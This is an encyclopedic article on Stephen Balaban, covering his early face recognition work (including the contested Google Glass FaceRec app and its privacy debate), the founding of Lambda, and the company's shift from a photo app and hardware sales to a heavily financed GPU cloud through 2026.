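# Stephen Balaban: software engineer, co-founder of Lambda and its chief executive until 2026

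## Education, Perceptio and face recognition, 2011–2015

Stephen Balaban is a machine learning engineer who, with his twin brother Michael, founded Lambda, a Californian company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. He ran it until May 2026. Michel Combes, a former head of the telephone company Sprint, then became chief executive and Balaban became chief technology officer, according to Lambda (2026) and Bloomberg's *AI Cloud Provider Lambda Taps Former Sprint CEO as New Leader* (2026). The company started with face recognition software, then made a photo app called Dreamscope and sold computers before it began renting out computing power.

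Nearly everything Balaban has worked on involves neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights rather than on rules written by a programmer. A computer adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on examples. This adjustment is called training, and running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic on very long lists of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw video games, suit this work because they do many calculations at once. A GPU cloud rents out such chips in data centres over the internet.

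An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another's service. A developer can add face recognition to an app without building the technology. The app sends a photograph to another company's API and receives the result over the internet.

### Michigan and Perceptio

Balaban completed a double major in economics and computer science at the University of Michigan in 2011, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computers that interviewed him and his brother around the end of 2020. In his teens he had run a profitable business, apparently in e-books, which he discussed on the Founders First podcast *How Stephen Balaban Evolved from eBooks to Deep Learning Hardware*. In a 2023 Future Nexus podcast, *Powering the AI revolution from DeepDream to Dall-E*, he traced his interest in AI to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

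In late 2012 he joined Perceptio as a software engineer and its first employee. The researchers Nicolas Pinto and Zak Stone had founded it in Silicon Valley that year. Pinto described its origins in a 2016 talk (LDV Capital, *Nicolas Pinto Predicted the Deep Learning Tsunami but Not the Velocity*). As a graduate student from 2006, he had searched for good computer vision models by brute force. He generated a large number of random designs, let each one learn, tested them all on a visual task, kept the best and repeated the process. This took far more computing power than a university laboratory usually had. Cheap GPUs had just become programmable, so Pinto's group built its own machines and software around them.

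At Perceptio, Balaban's first job in the field, the founders applied these methods on the phone. Most people in the field then ran neural networks on large clusters of computers, and Pinto recalled colleagues asking why he would even try to run them on a handset. He gave two reasons. Photographs that stay on the phone stay private, and a program on the phone can process dozens of camera frames a second, only a fraction of which would ever reach a remote server. Perceptio used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across every part of an image and so can detect a feature wherever it appears. According to a speaker biography of Balaban from TDK Ventures, an investment firm, Perceptio trained and optimised these networks to run on the iPhone's own GPU.

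In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, changed that picture, and Balaban has discussed the result several times. *Deep learning and face recognition* (Balaban, 2015) compares it with an earlier experiment at Google, in which Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on YouTube images with 1,000 machines and 16,000 processor cores. AlexNet reached similar performance with one computer and two GPUs. It entered the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in recognising what photographs show, against programs that relied on hand-engineered features, meaning rules programmers had written for turning pixels into useful measurements. AlexNet learned its own features, and Balaban put its gain over these rivals at 37%.

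Balaban wrote that AlexNet opened the way to feature learning "without large scale server infrastructure", which meant that a company with a handful of staff could use the technique. Interviewed by Investment Reports in 2026 as chief technology officer, he recalled that his job in Lambda's early days was to read the latest research papers, and he singled out AlexNet as one of the first to use Nvidia's GPUs to train image recognition networks.

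### When Apple bought Perceptio and when Lambda began

Published accounts differ on when Apple bought Perceptio and when Balaban founded Lambda. The Next Platform reports that Apple bought Perceptio in August 2013, ten months after Balaban joined, and that he founded Lambda a few months later. Most other accounts say he founded Lambda in 2012, before Apple bought Perceptio in 2015.

Apple probably bought Perceptio between late 2014 and October 2015. It confirmed the deal on 5 October 2015, as AppleInsider's *Apple buys machine learning firm Perceptio, suggests development of imaging AI* reported. Digital Trends' *Apple snaps up a startup with facial recognition* added that Perceptio had talked to the news site Re/code about its plans the year before, which makes a sale in 2013 unlikely. Apple may have confirmed the deal some time after making it, since it seldom comments on small purchases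 and AppleInsider's sources said Stone was already in an Apple office. Pinto's biography on The Org, *Nicolas Pinto*, dates the sale to late 2014. August 2013 could be when Balaban himself left Perceptio, since that would fit the ten months, but this is a guess.

The later date for Lambda's founding, after August 2013, cannot be right, because SiliconANGLE's *Lambda Labs Develops Facial Recognition for Google Glass* (2013) described a working product from Lambda Labs, as the company then called itself, on 28 May that year. Lambda gives 2012 as its founding year, as did Balaban in his Investment Reports interview. Lekhi's company profile for Contrary Research, *Lambda* (2025), also gives 2012 in the text, but 2015 in the summary box. The box may give 2015 because Michael Balaban, until then an engineer at the social network Nextdoor, joined his brother full time that year and the company took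 seed money.

If Lambda was already running in 2012 and Balaban joined Perceptio only towards the end of that year, he must have worked on two face recognition ventures at once for some months. TDK Ventures' biography places Perceptio before Lambda, which conflicts with The Next Platform's date for his hiring unless he joined Perceptio and started Lambda in the last weeks of 2012.

### The face recognition API

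Lambda's first opportunity came in June 2012, when Facebook bought Face.com and shut down its popular face recognition API. Pinto's research group had used Face.com's system as the commercial standard to beat. According to Lekhi, the shutdown stranded more than 45,000 developers whose apps depended on the API. Lambda was then working on HeadsUp, a contact book app that used its own computer vision software. It dropped the app and offered the software as the Lambda Face API. The service was free at first and returned results in a form compatible with Face.com's, which spared developers much of the work of switching.

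Within a year, Lekhi writes, the API had over 1,000 active developers and handled more than 5 million calls (requests from apps) a month. In May 2013, Biometric Update's *Lambda Labs set to launch facial recognition API for Google Glass* repeated the same developer count from the news site TechCrunch. Some years later, VentureBeat reported "thousands of developers" and the same 5 million calls. These figures seem to come from the company. If they are right, Lambda had about one developer for every 45 that Face.com left behind, and it answered about two requests a second on average. That was real use for a company of its size, but still a small business.

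### Google Glass

Google Glass brought Balaban his first wide press coverage. Glass was a prototype pair of glasses that had a camera and a tiny display and exchanged data with the wearer's phone. In the spring of 2013, only developers and other early testers had it, and Google hoped to sell it to the public within a year. In May, Lambda announced a version of its API for Glass app developers.

The software did less than many headlines implied. Popular Science's *Will Google (And The US Government) Permit Google Glass To Recognize Faces* explained that the wearer took a photograph, sent it off for analysis and waited a short while for an answer. SiliconANGLE reported that the software did not work in real time and could recognise only people whom the wearer had already photographed and tagged. Lambda promised a real-time version. Fox News' *Eye spy* (2015), an article from May 2013 despite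 the later date on its page, opened with wearers instantly looking up faces in a crowd, but later explained that other developers would have to supply the faces. It gave the example of a doctor with 1,000 patients who wants a patient's name and medical history while on rounds.

Balaban told Fox News that Lambda had no plans to offer a global database of faces. "That's probably not a good idea," he said. His statement did not limit the databases that Lambda's customers might build, and whether a bystander could be recognised would depend on those databases.

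In May eight members of Congress had written to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, asking among other things whether the company would allow face recognition on Glass. They wanted an answer by 14 June. In early June Google announced that it would not approve any face recognition apps for Glass until it had strong privacy protections in place. MIT Technology Review's *Google Irks Developers with Ruling on Facial-Recognition Apps* (2013) reported that the new developer policy also covered voiceprints and any use of the camera or microphone to immediately identify anyone but the wearer. Because Google controlled what the display could show, it could perhaps even stop a user from sending a photograph elsewhere for recognition and reading the result on Glass.

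The year before, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, had recommended a moratorium on commercial face recognition until legal standards were in place. It did so in comments to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to EPIC's *Google Bans Facial Recognition Glass Apps* (2013). Google's ban was much narrower, covering only which apps the company would approve for Glass. Engadget expected hackers to get the software running anyway.

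Balaban thought the ban was a mistake. He told MIT Technology Review that face recognition was "a core functionality" of a wearable computer and that whichever device succeeded would have it. He also complained that Google was building a "walled garden" in which developers would think about what the company might approve before what they could make. Balaban had a commercial interest in the matter, but he was not the only developer affected. The ban also stopped a Glass app by Lance Nanek that let clinicians confirm a patient's identity and see allergies and prescriptions at once. Nanek's app worked from a fixed set of patients' faces, but Google's rule did not distinguish it from apps that could name people on the street.

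By July, Balaban was working around the ban. He told NPR correspondent Steve Henn, in Michigan Public's *Clever Hacks Give Google Glass Many Unintended Powers*, that he was building a different operating system for Glass, one outside Google's control. He added that Google's reaction to his face recognition work had not surprised him.

Sources disagree about how far the system got. The Conversation's *Smile! Face recognition for Google Glass is here, thanks to hackers* credited him with a finished operating system and with software that scanned a face and listed the friends and interests the wearer shared with that person. Press coverage five months later described a Lambda app that could not do this. Balaban's conference biography, in InfoconDB's *Stephen Balaban*, lists an "alternative launcher" among his Glass projects, and a launcher is usually just the program that shows the home screen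 and starts other apps. The Conversation probably mistook a goal or a demonstration for a working product.

Google had assured Congress that it had built Glass "to put users in control". The Conversation objected that this made the wearer responsible but did nothing for the people in front of the camera, who had not agreed to any terms and could not change any settings. Google had promised only to keep face recognition out of its "own services", which did not cover independent developers such as Balaban. Any recognition system also needs a stored collection of faces for comparison, and it was unclear which institutions, at home or abroad, would own that collection or have access to it. Ten privacy regulators, including those of Australia, Canada and the European Commission, were also questioning Google.

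### FaceRec and the Lambda Hat

In December 2013 Balaban prepared to release FaceRec, an unauthorised Google Glass app, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. FaceRec took a photograph every ten seconds, picked out faces, licence plates and computer screens, and attached the place and time to each picture. It also sorted the pictures by how many people were in them, separating conversations between two people from crowds, as 9to5Google's *Unauthorized face recognition app ‘FaceRec’ to soon be available on Google Glass* reported. A wearer could then look up whom they had talked to at a certain hotel the previous month. According to SiliconANGLE's *Another reason to hate Google Glass* (2013), the app stored everything in the cloud.

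FaceRec had no database of names and was too slow to identify anyone on the spot. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, citing Forbes, reported that users had to label faces by hand or write their own script to take the data from Facebook, in breach of Facebook's terms. Google would not distribute the app, so owners also had to switch Glass into a debugging mode and install it directly. Balaban cited this in his defence, saying FaceRec was "really just for the Glass-hacking and developer community". 9to5Google pointed out that this was a weak defence, because almost everyone who owned Glass in 2013 belonged to that community or could follow its instructions.

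The Lambda Hat was an alternative in case Google blocked FaceRec altogether, since Lambda would need nobody's approval for its own device. It was a $225 Android-based cap with a camera. Its battery lasted much longer than that of Glass, which mattered because the hat took photographs continuously. Lambda planned to start taking advance orders the following week. Balaban was by now presenting Lambda to conference audiences as "a wearable computing company".

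His public position had also changed since May. He now looked forward to software that would recognise "people you've never met before" and immediately show what the wearer had in common with them. At a conference, it might point out every engineer with Android experience or every potential investor. 9to5Google wrote that the developers hoped to connect FaceRec to Facebook and build a large store of information. These plans come close to the global database he had called a bad idea seven months earlier, or would at least require somebody to have one.

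Balaban said that "some of the applications definitely outweigh the privacy issues," citing people with Alzheimer's disease who forget relatives' names, and blind people. These are good examples, but they do not need much of what FaceRec did. A person who forgets family members needs a small album of familiar faces, which even the first Glass software could have handled. Of the proposed uses, identifying people at a networking event is the one that requires strangers' data, and it is the weakest reason to override their privacy. SiliconANGLE, whose headline called FaceRec another reason to hate Glass, objected that it would make spying on people easier.

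### The 2015 review paper

Balaban's next substantial publication was *Deep learning and face recognition*, a review of the field that he wrote to accompany a talk in May 2015. It explains how systems had moved from hand-engineered features to learned ones, and how much they still relied on preparing the image first. Facebook's DeepFace, for example, built a three-dimensional model of each face and used it to turn the face towards the camera before passing the image to a neural network.

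At the centre of the paper is a comparison of results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The test was face verification, in which a program sees two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. These are some of the results that Balaban listed:

| System | Training images (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (announced) | not given | 99.85% |
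| Google FaceNet | 200 | 99.63% |
| DeepID3 | 0.29 | 99.53% |
| Facebook DeepFace | 4.4 | 97.35% |
| High-dimensional LBP (hand-engineered features) | 0.099 | 95.17% |

Balaban concluded that the benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best programs scored too close to 100% to be distinguished by it. His figures support this. FaceNet led DeepID3 by a tenth of a percentage point, about the margin of error on either score, although Google had trained FaceNet on nearly 700 times as many images.

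Balaban also objected that professional photographers had taken most of the test's pictures in good light, so a high score was weak evidence that a program would work on phone snapshots. He thought the benchmark gave too little weight to false accepts, in which a program mistakes two different people for the same person. Dong Yi and colleagues had proposed a stricter test for this. Balaban agreed that the field needed one, but thought it also needed a much larger public dataset.

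Balaban's paper also discussed access to training data. Google's private collection held more than 260 million images of 8 million people, while the largest public one on his list, CASIA-WebFace, held 494,000 images of 10,575 people. He called the trend toward large private datasets "disconcerting" because progress might end up confined to those who owned the data. FaceNet's developers had measured how the number of training images affected accuracy. After 700 hours of training, a network that had learned from 2.6 million images correctly matched 76.3% of the pairs that showed the same person. The figure rose to 85.1% with 26 million images, but only to 86.2% with 260 million. These results suggest that a public dataset of tens of millions of images, the size Balaban proposed, would have given outsiders most of the benefit.

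He suggested that the photo-sharing companies publish a research dataset of faces. He cited estimates that users uploaded 700 million pictures a day to Snapchat, 500 million to WhatsApp and 350 million to Facebook. Such a dataset has to mark which pictures show the same person but does not have to name anyone, so the proposal does not flatly contradict his 2013 remark about a global database. The paper does not discuss whether the people in the photographs would have to agree, even though the lack of consent from bystanders had been the main objection to his work on Glass.

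## From a photo app to GPU computers and a GPU cloud, 2015–2023

Lambda's face recognition service apparently did not earn enough to support the company. Balaban told Investment Reports that before Lambda had venture capital, it added a consulting business in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) "to stay alive".

Michael Balaban, who joined full time in March 2015, had studied discrete mathematics and computer science at Michigan. At Nextdoor he had worked on the servers behind the news feed and designed much of the advertising system. He added experience running a service for many users to Stephen's knowledge of neural networks. Michael told The Next Platform that they did not know exactly what the company would become, and that they read research papers to find something to build.

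### Dreamscope

They built Dreamscope, an app that used neural networks to alter photographs. It appeared on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products, on 14 July 2015, according to hunted.space's *Dreamscope*. Users uploaded a picture and chose from 15 filters, or 18 with a free account, Popular Science reported that month.

The best-known filters used DeepDream, a program that Google had released a few weeks earlier. An image-recognition network normally takes in a picture and outputs a label, such as "dog". DeepDream changes the picture while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the network detects a slight likeness to a dog in part of a cloud, the program adjusts the pixels to strengthen the likeness a little, then repeats the step many times. *Deepdream prototypes* (Kogan, 2015) lists "pig-snails", "camel-birds" and "puppy slugs" among the results.

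Repainting a photo in the style of an artwork takes a different method, which Leon Gatys and colleagues at the University of Tübingen described in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. They used a convolutional network to separate an image's content from its style, as Google Research's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* explains. The network's deeper layers respond to objects and their arrangement, so the program uses them to measure content. It measures style by which colours and textures tend to occur together, wherever they are in the picture. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the content matches the photograph and the style matches the painting.

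Michael Balaban recalled that this paper gave the brothers the idea for the app. His memory must be slightly wrong, because Dreamscope was online several weeks before the paper came out. At the end of August, The Next Web's *Machine or Picasso?* (2015) still said that no app offered the technique. Lambda probably launched Dreamscope with DeepDream and added the painting styles later.

### The Amazon bill

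Both methods run a network many times for every picture, so Dreamscope needed GPUs. Lambda began with one GPU server, which it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Then a post on Reddit became popular, and at one point 30,000 people a day were signing up. The AWS bill reached $40,000 a month. The brothers expected to run out of money within two to three months.

They found that Amazon was renting them ordinary hardware, and they estimated that they could build the same capacity for $60,000. After moving the work to their own machines, they used AWS only for the front end, the part of the service that users see. Their AWS bill fell by 95%, to about $2,000 a month. This saved them $38,000 a month, so the machines paid for themselves in about 1.6 months.

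This sum counts only the price of the machines, not electricity, premises, repairs or the brothers' own labour. Michael Balaban said the problem was finding somewhere to put the machines and paying for the power, not buying and assembling the parts. Space in a commercial data centre was expensive, so they installed the machines in a friend's mansion, which had a large power supply. Another company would probably have paid more for its premises.

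Even so, the missing costs would have had to be very large to change the answer. With running costs of $10,000 a month, Lambda would have recovered its $60,000 in a little over two months, and with $18,000 a month in three. The greater risk was that people would tire of the app, leaving Lambda to find a use or a buyer for servers that it could have stopped renting at short notice. Michael Balaban was careful about applying the example to later years, saying around the end of 2020 that the hardware had changed and that the brothers now had "a slightly different view".

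### From the app to selling computers

At the end of 2016 the founders concluded that many other people working on AI had the same problem and would run out of money if they kept renting from AWS. They also thought the existing sellers of AI servers were weak, because those companies relied on salespeople with little technical knowledge, whereas the Balabans had run such machines for their own product. They began selling computers online, including on Amazon's store, and decided that this was a better business than the app. One reason was that every new Dreamscope user added to Lambda's computing costs, while every computer sold brought in revenue.

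Some accounts put the first hardware sales earlier. Lekhi writes that they began "following 2013". Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, and SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud compute startup Lambda raises $320M at $1.5B valuation* (2024) both date the change to 2017. Late 2016 or 2017 is much more likely, since the founders traced the idea to Dreamscope's bills, which came after the summer of 2015.

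Lambda's first two main products came out in 2017. The Quad was a desktop workstation with four GPUs. The Blade was a server for a data centre rack, and by 2020 it could hold ten GPUs. Lekhi describes them as some of the first ready-to-use deep learning machines for under $20,000. Lambda installed the usual neural network software before delivery.

According to Sacra, most early customers were researchers working on image recognition, speech generation or language, and buyers included Amazon, Apple, MIT and the arms manufacturer Raytheon. Universities took an early interest, and Stephen Balaban said in the 2020 interview that Lambda had customers at 47 of the 50 research universities with the largest endowments.

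Balaban wrote many of the technical articles that Lambda used to reach these people. Plushcap's index of the company's blog lists his speed comparisons from October 2018 between Nvidia's gaming GPUs and its much more expensive data centre models. In February 2019 he explained how to run GPT-2, OpenAI's new text generator, on one's own computer. In April 2020 he published an analysis of the total cost of owning a GPU cluster. Such an analysis normally includes the power, housing and upkeep that the Dreamscope example left out.

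### RenderNet

Balaban was also third of the four co-authors on *RenderNet* (Nguyen-Phuoc, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, a major machine learning conference. The paper describes a neural network trained to turn three-dimensional shapes into two-dimensional pictures, including the shading and which parts of an object hide others. The network could also help reconstruct an object from a single picture, with a program adjusting its estimates of the object's shape, pose, lighting and texture until the network's rendering matched the picture.

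The first two authors were Thu Nguyen-Phuoc, of the University of Bath, and Chuan Li, of Lambda. The Next Platform also credits Lambda with *HoloGAN* (2019), a network that learns about three-dimensional form from ordinary photographs, but Balaban was not an author of that paper.

### Lambda Stack and the GPU Cloud

In 2018 Lambda released Lambda Stack, a package that installs the main neural network programs and the Nvidia software they depend on. These programs work only with certain versions of one another, so setting up a machine by hand can take a long time. Lambda Stack reduced this to one step and also ran on computers from other makers. Lekhi reports that more than 50,000 machine learning teams have used it.

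Lambda opened its GPU Cloud the same year and began renting out GPUs, although it had advised customers to stop renting from AWS. The founders saw no conflict because they expected customers to develop models on their own computers and rent extra capacity when they needed it, at a lower price than Amazon's.

Michael Balaban argued that Lambda could charge less because a data centre serving only AI could have less duplicate equipment and pack its machines more tightly. He said Amazon had built AWS to suit online shops, for which an hour's interruption can be very costly, so its data centres contain a lot of duplicate equipment. A training run that takes three days can usually survive an hour's delay, and the data centre's distance from the user hardly matters once the data is there. He said that a typical cloud data centre could power and cool 11 to 14 kilowatts of equipment in each rack,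 compared with as much as 50 kilowatts with chillers built into the racks.

This argument fits training better than inference, because people waiting for an app to respond notice an outage, as Dreamscope's users would have. In 2020 most of Lambda's customers were training models, so the distinction mattered less than it would later.

That May, Lambda added eight-GPU machines, which customers could rent by the hour without a long contract. Lambda's *Cutting the cost of deep learning* attributed a large increase in demand to researchers working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. By the end of the year, the cloud ran from sites in California and Texas.

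### Echelon and the Tensorbook

In October 2020, Balaban announced Echelon, a complete cluster of servers, storage and fast networking that Lambda designed for teams training one neural network on many GPUs. The GPUs have to keep exchanging results during training, and slow connections can leave them idle. The smallest version had 40 GPUs in one rack and cost around $650,000. The Balabans told The Next Platform that racks of Nvidia's DGX computers with the same GPUs might cost $1.2 million. The largest standard version had 800 GPUs in twenty racks. Balaban wrote in his Lambda launch post that four racks could train BERT, a Google language model, on the text of Wikipedia in minutes instead of days.

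The Tensorbook, a laptop with a GPU suited to neural networks, was already in its second generation by November 2018, when Balaban wrote a set-up guide for it. Many accounts wrongly date it to April 2022, when Lambda released a version with Razer, a maker of gaming computers, priced from $3,499. In the Lambda (2022) press release, Balaban said that most machine learning engineers had no GPU laptop and had to log in to a shared remote machine, away from their own files. With a Tensorbook they could train small models and show them to colleagues on the spot, then use the GPU Cloud for bigger jobs.

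In the same press release, Lambda claimed thousands of organisations as customers, including the US Department of Defense, the five largest technology companies and 97% of the top American research universities. Lekhi gives the last figure as 97% of all US universities, which is a much larger claim. Lambda continued to sell computers alongside its cloud until 2025.

### Investors and revenue

Lambda raised its first seed money in 2015. Gradient Ventures, Google's venture fund for AI, invested in 2017, four years after Google kept Balaban's face recognition software off Glass. The founders did not disclose the amount. Lekhi puts Lambda's total seed funding from 2015 to 2018 at about $4 million, from Gradient, 1517 Fund and Bloomberg Beta.

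Balaban said in 2020 that Lambda had been profitable since the Gradient investment and had tripled its revenue two years in a row. The company, which then had nearly 30 employees, did not publish its accounts, so both claims rest on his word. They are plausible for a small firm selling expensive machines, but its starting revenue is unknown, so even ninefold growth could have left it a fairly modest business.

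In July 2021 Lambda announced its Series A, or first main funding round. It sold $15 million of new shares to investors and arranged to borrow up to $9.5 million from Silicon Valley Bank. Balaban wrote in the announcement that the loan would pay for cloud equipment and the hardware business's day-to-day needs, and that the money from the share sale would help the company hire engineers. He wanted access to computing to become "as effortless and ubiquitous as electricity". Razer was the only major new investor. The list of investors and advisers included Nicolas Pinto of Perceptio.

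Lambda raised its $44 million Series B in March 2023. Mercato Partners, an investment firm, led the round, and its managing director Ryan Sanders joined Lambda's board. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, also invested. Lambda planned to use the money to buy H100s, Nvidia's newest data centre GPUs, and to improve its cloud for training.

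Neither announcement gave a valuation. Sacra supplies the figures in the last column:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018, seed | about $4 million | not given |
| July 2021, Series A | $15 million in shares, $9.5 million in debt | $87.5 million |
| November 2022 | $39.7 million | not given |
| March 2023, Series B | $44 million | $205.1 million |

The November 2022 entry comes from Lekhi, who calls it venture funding without naming a round. It seems to be separate from the Series B, because the four rows add up to $112.2 million and SiliconANGLE reported in July 2023 that Lambda had raised about $112 million.

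By the time of the Series B, Lambda was competing mainly on rental price. According to the trade publication DCD, it claimed to charge $1.10 an hour for an A100, the Nvidia GPU that came before the H100, against $2.46 at Google and $4.10 at Amazon. Such comparisons use standard hourly rates, but large customers who commit for a year or more usually pay less.

Lekhi gives Lambda's revenue as $20 million in 2022 and $250 million in 2023. Lambda had been selling hardware for years, so it is hard to believe that the whole company's revenue grew more than twelvefold in one year. The 2022 figure may cover only the cloud.

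In July 2023 the news site The Information reported that Nvidia was close to investing up to $300 million in Lambda at a valuation of $1 billion. When Lambda closed its next funding round in February 2024, The Next Platform noted that Nvidia was not among the investors.

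## Funding and large contracts, 2024–2026

In February 2024 Lambda raised $320 million, about five times the total it had previously raised by selling shares. By October 2026 it was seeking up to $4 billion in a single round, and its customers included Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia. Balaban was chief executive until May 2026, so the last of these deals came under Combes.

### Why a GPU cloud needs so much money

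A GPU cloud company buys its machines upfront and earns the money back by renting them out by the hour. Lambda priced its smallest Echelon cluster at about $16,250 per GPU in 2020, including the servers and network, and in 2023 it charged $1.10 an hour for an A100. At those prices, a GPU would earn at most $9,636 a year. Recovering the purchase price would take about 20 months of constant use, and longer after paying for electricity, space and staff. A company that wants to grow has to buy its next machines well before then.

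A company can pay for them by selling new shares in a funding round. The company and the investors first agree on a pre-money valuation, the value of the company before the new money arrives. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. If investors put $25 million into a company with a pre-money valuation of $75 million, they own a quarter of it. The company never has to repay them, but existing shareholders now own a smaller part of it.

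Borrowing doesn't change who owns a company, but lenders want collateral. In a loan backed by GPUs, the cloud company usually sets up a separate subsidiary that borrows the money, buys the chips and collects the rent. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can seize the chips. In April 2024, Lambda arranged such a loan of up to $500 million to expand its on-demand cloud, which customers rent by the hour. Macquarie Group, an Australian bank, led the lending. Latham & Watkins (2024), Macquarie's law firm, called the loan the first of its kind. Hourly customers can leave at any time, so these lenders probably took more risk than those who later lent against long contracts.

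In a leaseback, a supplier sells equipment and then rents it back from the buyer. The buyer gains steady income, which helps it borrow, and the supplier can use the equipment without owning or housing it.

### Series C, D and E

Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology Fund (USIT) led Lambda's Series C in February 2024. Lambda gave its valuation as over $1.5 billion and said it would spend the funding on Nvidia GPUs, very fast networking, a lot of data centre space and new software for its GPU cloud.

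A year later, the investment firms Andra Capital and SGW led the $480 million Series D. This time Nvidia bought shares, as did Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. The hardware manufacturers Pegatron, Supermicro, Wistron and Wiwynn also invested. The $2.5 billion valuation comes from outside the company. SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure startup Lambda closes $480M investment* (2025) gave it as a reported figure, and ABI Research's *AI Neocloud Firm Lambda Raises US$480 Million* described it as post-money. If both are right, the new shares made up 19.2% of the company.

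Lambda said that the Series D brought its total from share sales to $863 million. The seed money and the Series A through D rounds add up to that total without the $39.7 million that Lekhi lists for November 2022, so that money was probably a loan or an early part of the Series B, not a separate sale of shares.

The Series D money was for more GPUs and software to train, adapt and run models. Lambda expected demand to grow because reasoning models can give better answers if they do more computing during inference, so progress no longer depended only on larger training runs. Lambda estimated that training Llama, Meta's openly available model, cost about $120 million, so 100 times as much training would cost $12 billion. Using 100 times as much computing for inference might raise a cost of three cents to $3.

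The comparison understates the cost of inference, because a developer trains a model once but pays for every use. At $3 each, four billion answers also cost $12 billion. A company that rents out GPUs earns revenue from both training and inference.

TWG Global, a holding company run by Tull and Mark Walter, led the Series E in November 2025. Lambda (2025) said the money would help it build "gigawatt-scale AI factories", meaning data centres that draw around a billion watts. Balaban summed up the aim as "One person, one GPU" and compared computing to electricity, as he had in 2021.

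| Round | Raised | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series C, February 2024 | $320 million | USIT | over $1.5 billion (Lambda's figure) |
| Series D, February 2025 | $480 million | Andra Capital and SGW | $2.5 billion post-money (outside reports) |
| Series E, November 2025 | over $1.5 billion | TWG Global | $5.9 billion post-money (outside reports) |

### Nvidia rents back its GPUs

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent 18,000 GPUs from Lambda for $1.5 billion, making Nvidia Lambda's largest customer. Many accounts describe this as one four-year deal, which would work out to about $2.38 per GPU for every hour of the term.

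The deal had two parts, however, and their hourly prices appear very different. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor*, gives $1.3 billion over four years for the first 10,000 GPUs, or $3.71 per GPU per hour, and $200 million for another 8,000 over an unstated period. If the second part also ran for four years, it would cost only $0.71 per GPU per hour. At the first part's rate, $200 million would rent 8,000 GPUs for about nine months. The second contract is probably much shorter than the first, or covers older chips, and in either case the $2.38 average is a poor guide to the hourly price of either part.

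Dina calls the units servers, but they are almost certainly GPUs. A server for this work typically holds eight GPUs, so if Nvidia were renting 18,000 servers for four years, it would pay about 30 cents per GPU-hour, roughly a quarter of what Lambda charged for the older A100 in 2023.

Sacra puts Lambda's price for one version of the H100 at about $2.49 an hour, compared with $4.25 at CoreWeave, a larger competitor. Nvidia's rate of $3.71 is about 50% more than Lambda's price. That may be an ordinary rate if Nvidia is renting newer, faster chips. But if the chips are H100s, the rate is generous, since long commitments usually get a discount, and the contract would then partly be a way of supporting Lambda.

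### What Lambda stopped selling in 2025

Lambda stopped selling hardware in August 2025, eight years after the first Quad and Blade. In September it closed its inference API, which let developers use models running on Lambda's machines, and Lambda Chat, a chatbot service built on open models. Lambda had promised further work on Lambda Chat in its Series D announcement seven months earlier.

The hardware business Lambda gave up was large, with estimated sales of about $100 million to over $200 million a year. Sacra estimates the whole company's revenue at just over $250 million in the first half of 2025, so hardware may have brought in between a fifth and two fifths of that revenue.

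Hardware was also much less profitable than the cloud. Sacra puts Lambda's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sold, at about 50% overall and 61% for the cloud alone. If all non-cloud sales were hardware and came to $100 million a year, the hardware margin would have been only about 6%. At $200 million a year, it would have been about 34%.

Gross margin excludes the cost of raising capital, which makes the cloud business look better relative to hardware. Customers paid for the Blades they bought, but Lambda has to fund every GPU it rents out. When it left hardware, Lambda gave up a business that could largely fund itself and became more dependent on investors and lenders.

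Balaban's comments on the Series E suggest why he accepted this. He said the money would help Lambda develop very large data centres, and the announcement listed hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon), other businesses and leading AI developers as the source of demand. Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda* (2026) describes Lambda's move from serving developers to competing with CoreWeave for hyperscalers and the leading AI companies. One order from a hyperscaler could exceed many years of workstation sales. A chatbot of its own would also have made Lambda compete with AI companies it hoped to supply, although its small size makes this a lesser reason.

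### Microsoft and Anthropic

The first such order that Lambda announced came from Microsoft in November 2025, shortly before the Series E. Verdict describes a multibillion-dollar agreement for Lambda to install tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs for Microsoft. Lambda did not give an exact price. Microsoft was making similar deals elsewhere, including a five-year, $19.4 billion contract with Nebius, an Amsterdam company in the same business.

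Such contracts make borrowing easier. In August 2026 Lambda raised about $1 billion of private debt to buy GPUs that Microsoft will lease, according to *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). JPMorgan arranged the debt, which is short-dated, so Lambda must soon repay or replace it. Stanciuc argues that Lambda was borrowing against Microsoft's willingness to keep paying, and that Microsoft gets the computing power without taking on the debt. This is mostly right, but lenders also depend on Lambda, which has to install the machines and keep them running before Microsoft owes it anything.

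Earlier that month, two Lambda subsidiaries had taken out a $917 million leveraged loan, a type of loan that banks sell on to investors willing to accept more risk. Morgan Stanley led the sale, and investors had offered nearly $2 billion before the sale formally opened. The loan was to pay for GPUs and other equipment for a contract with Nvidia. Together the two deals brought in about $1.9 billion, more than Lambda had announced for the Series E.

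At the end of August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion over six years. Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company that also builds data centres, is developing the data centre for the deal in Nueces County, Texas, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). The site will draw roughly 350 megawatts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026).

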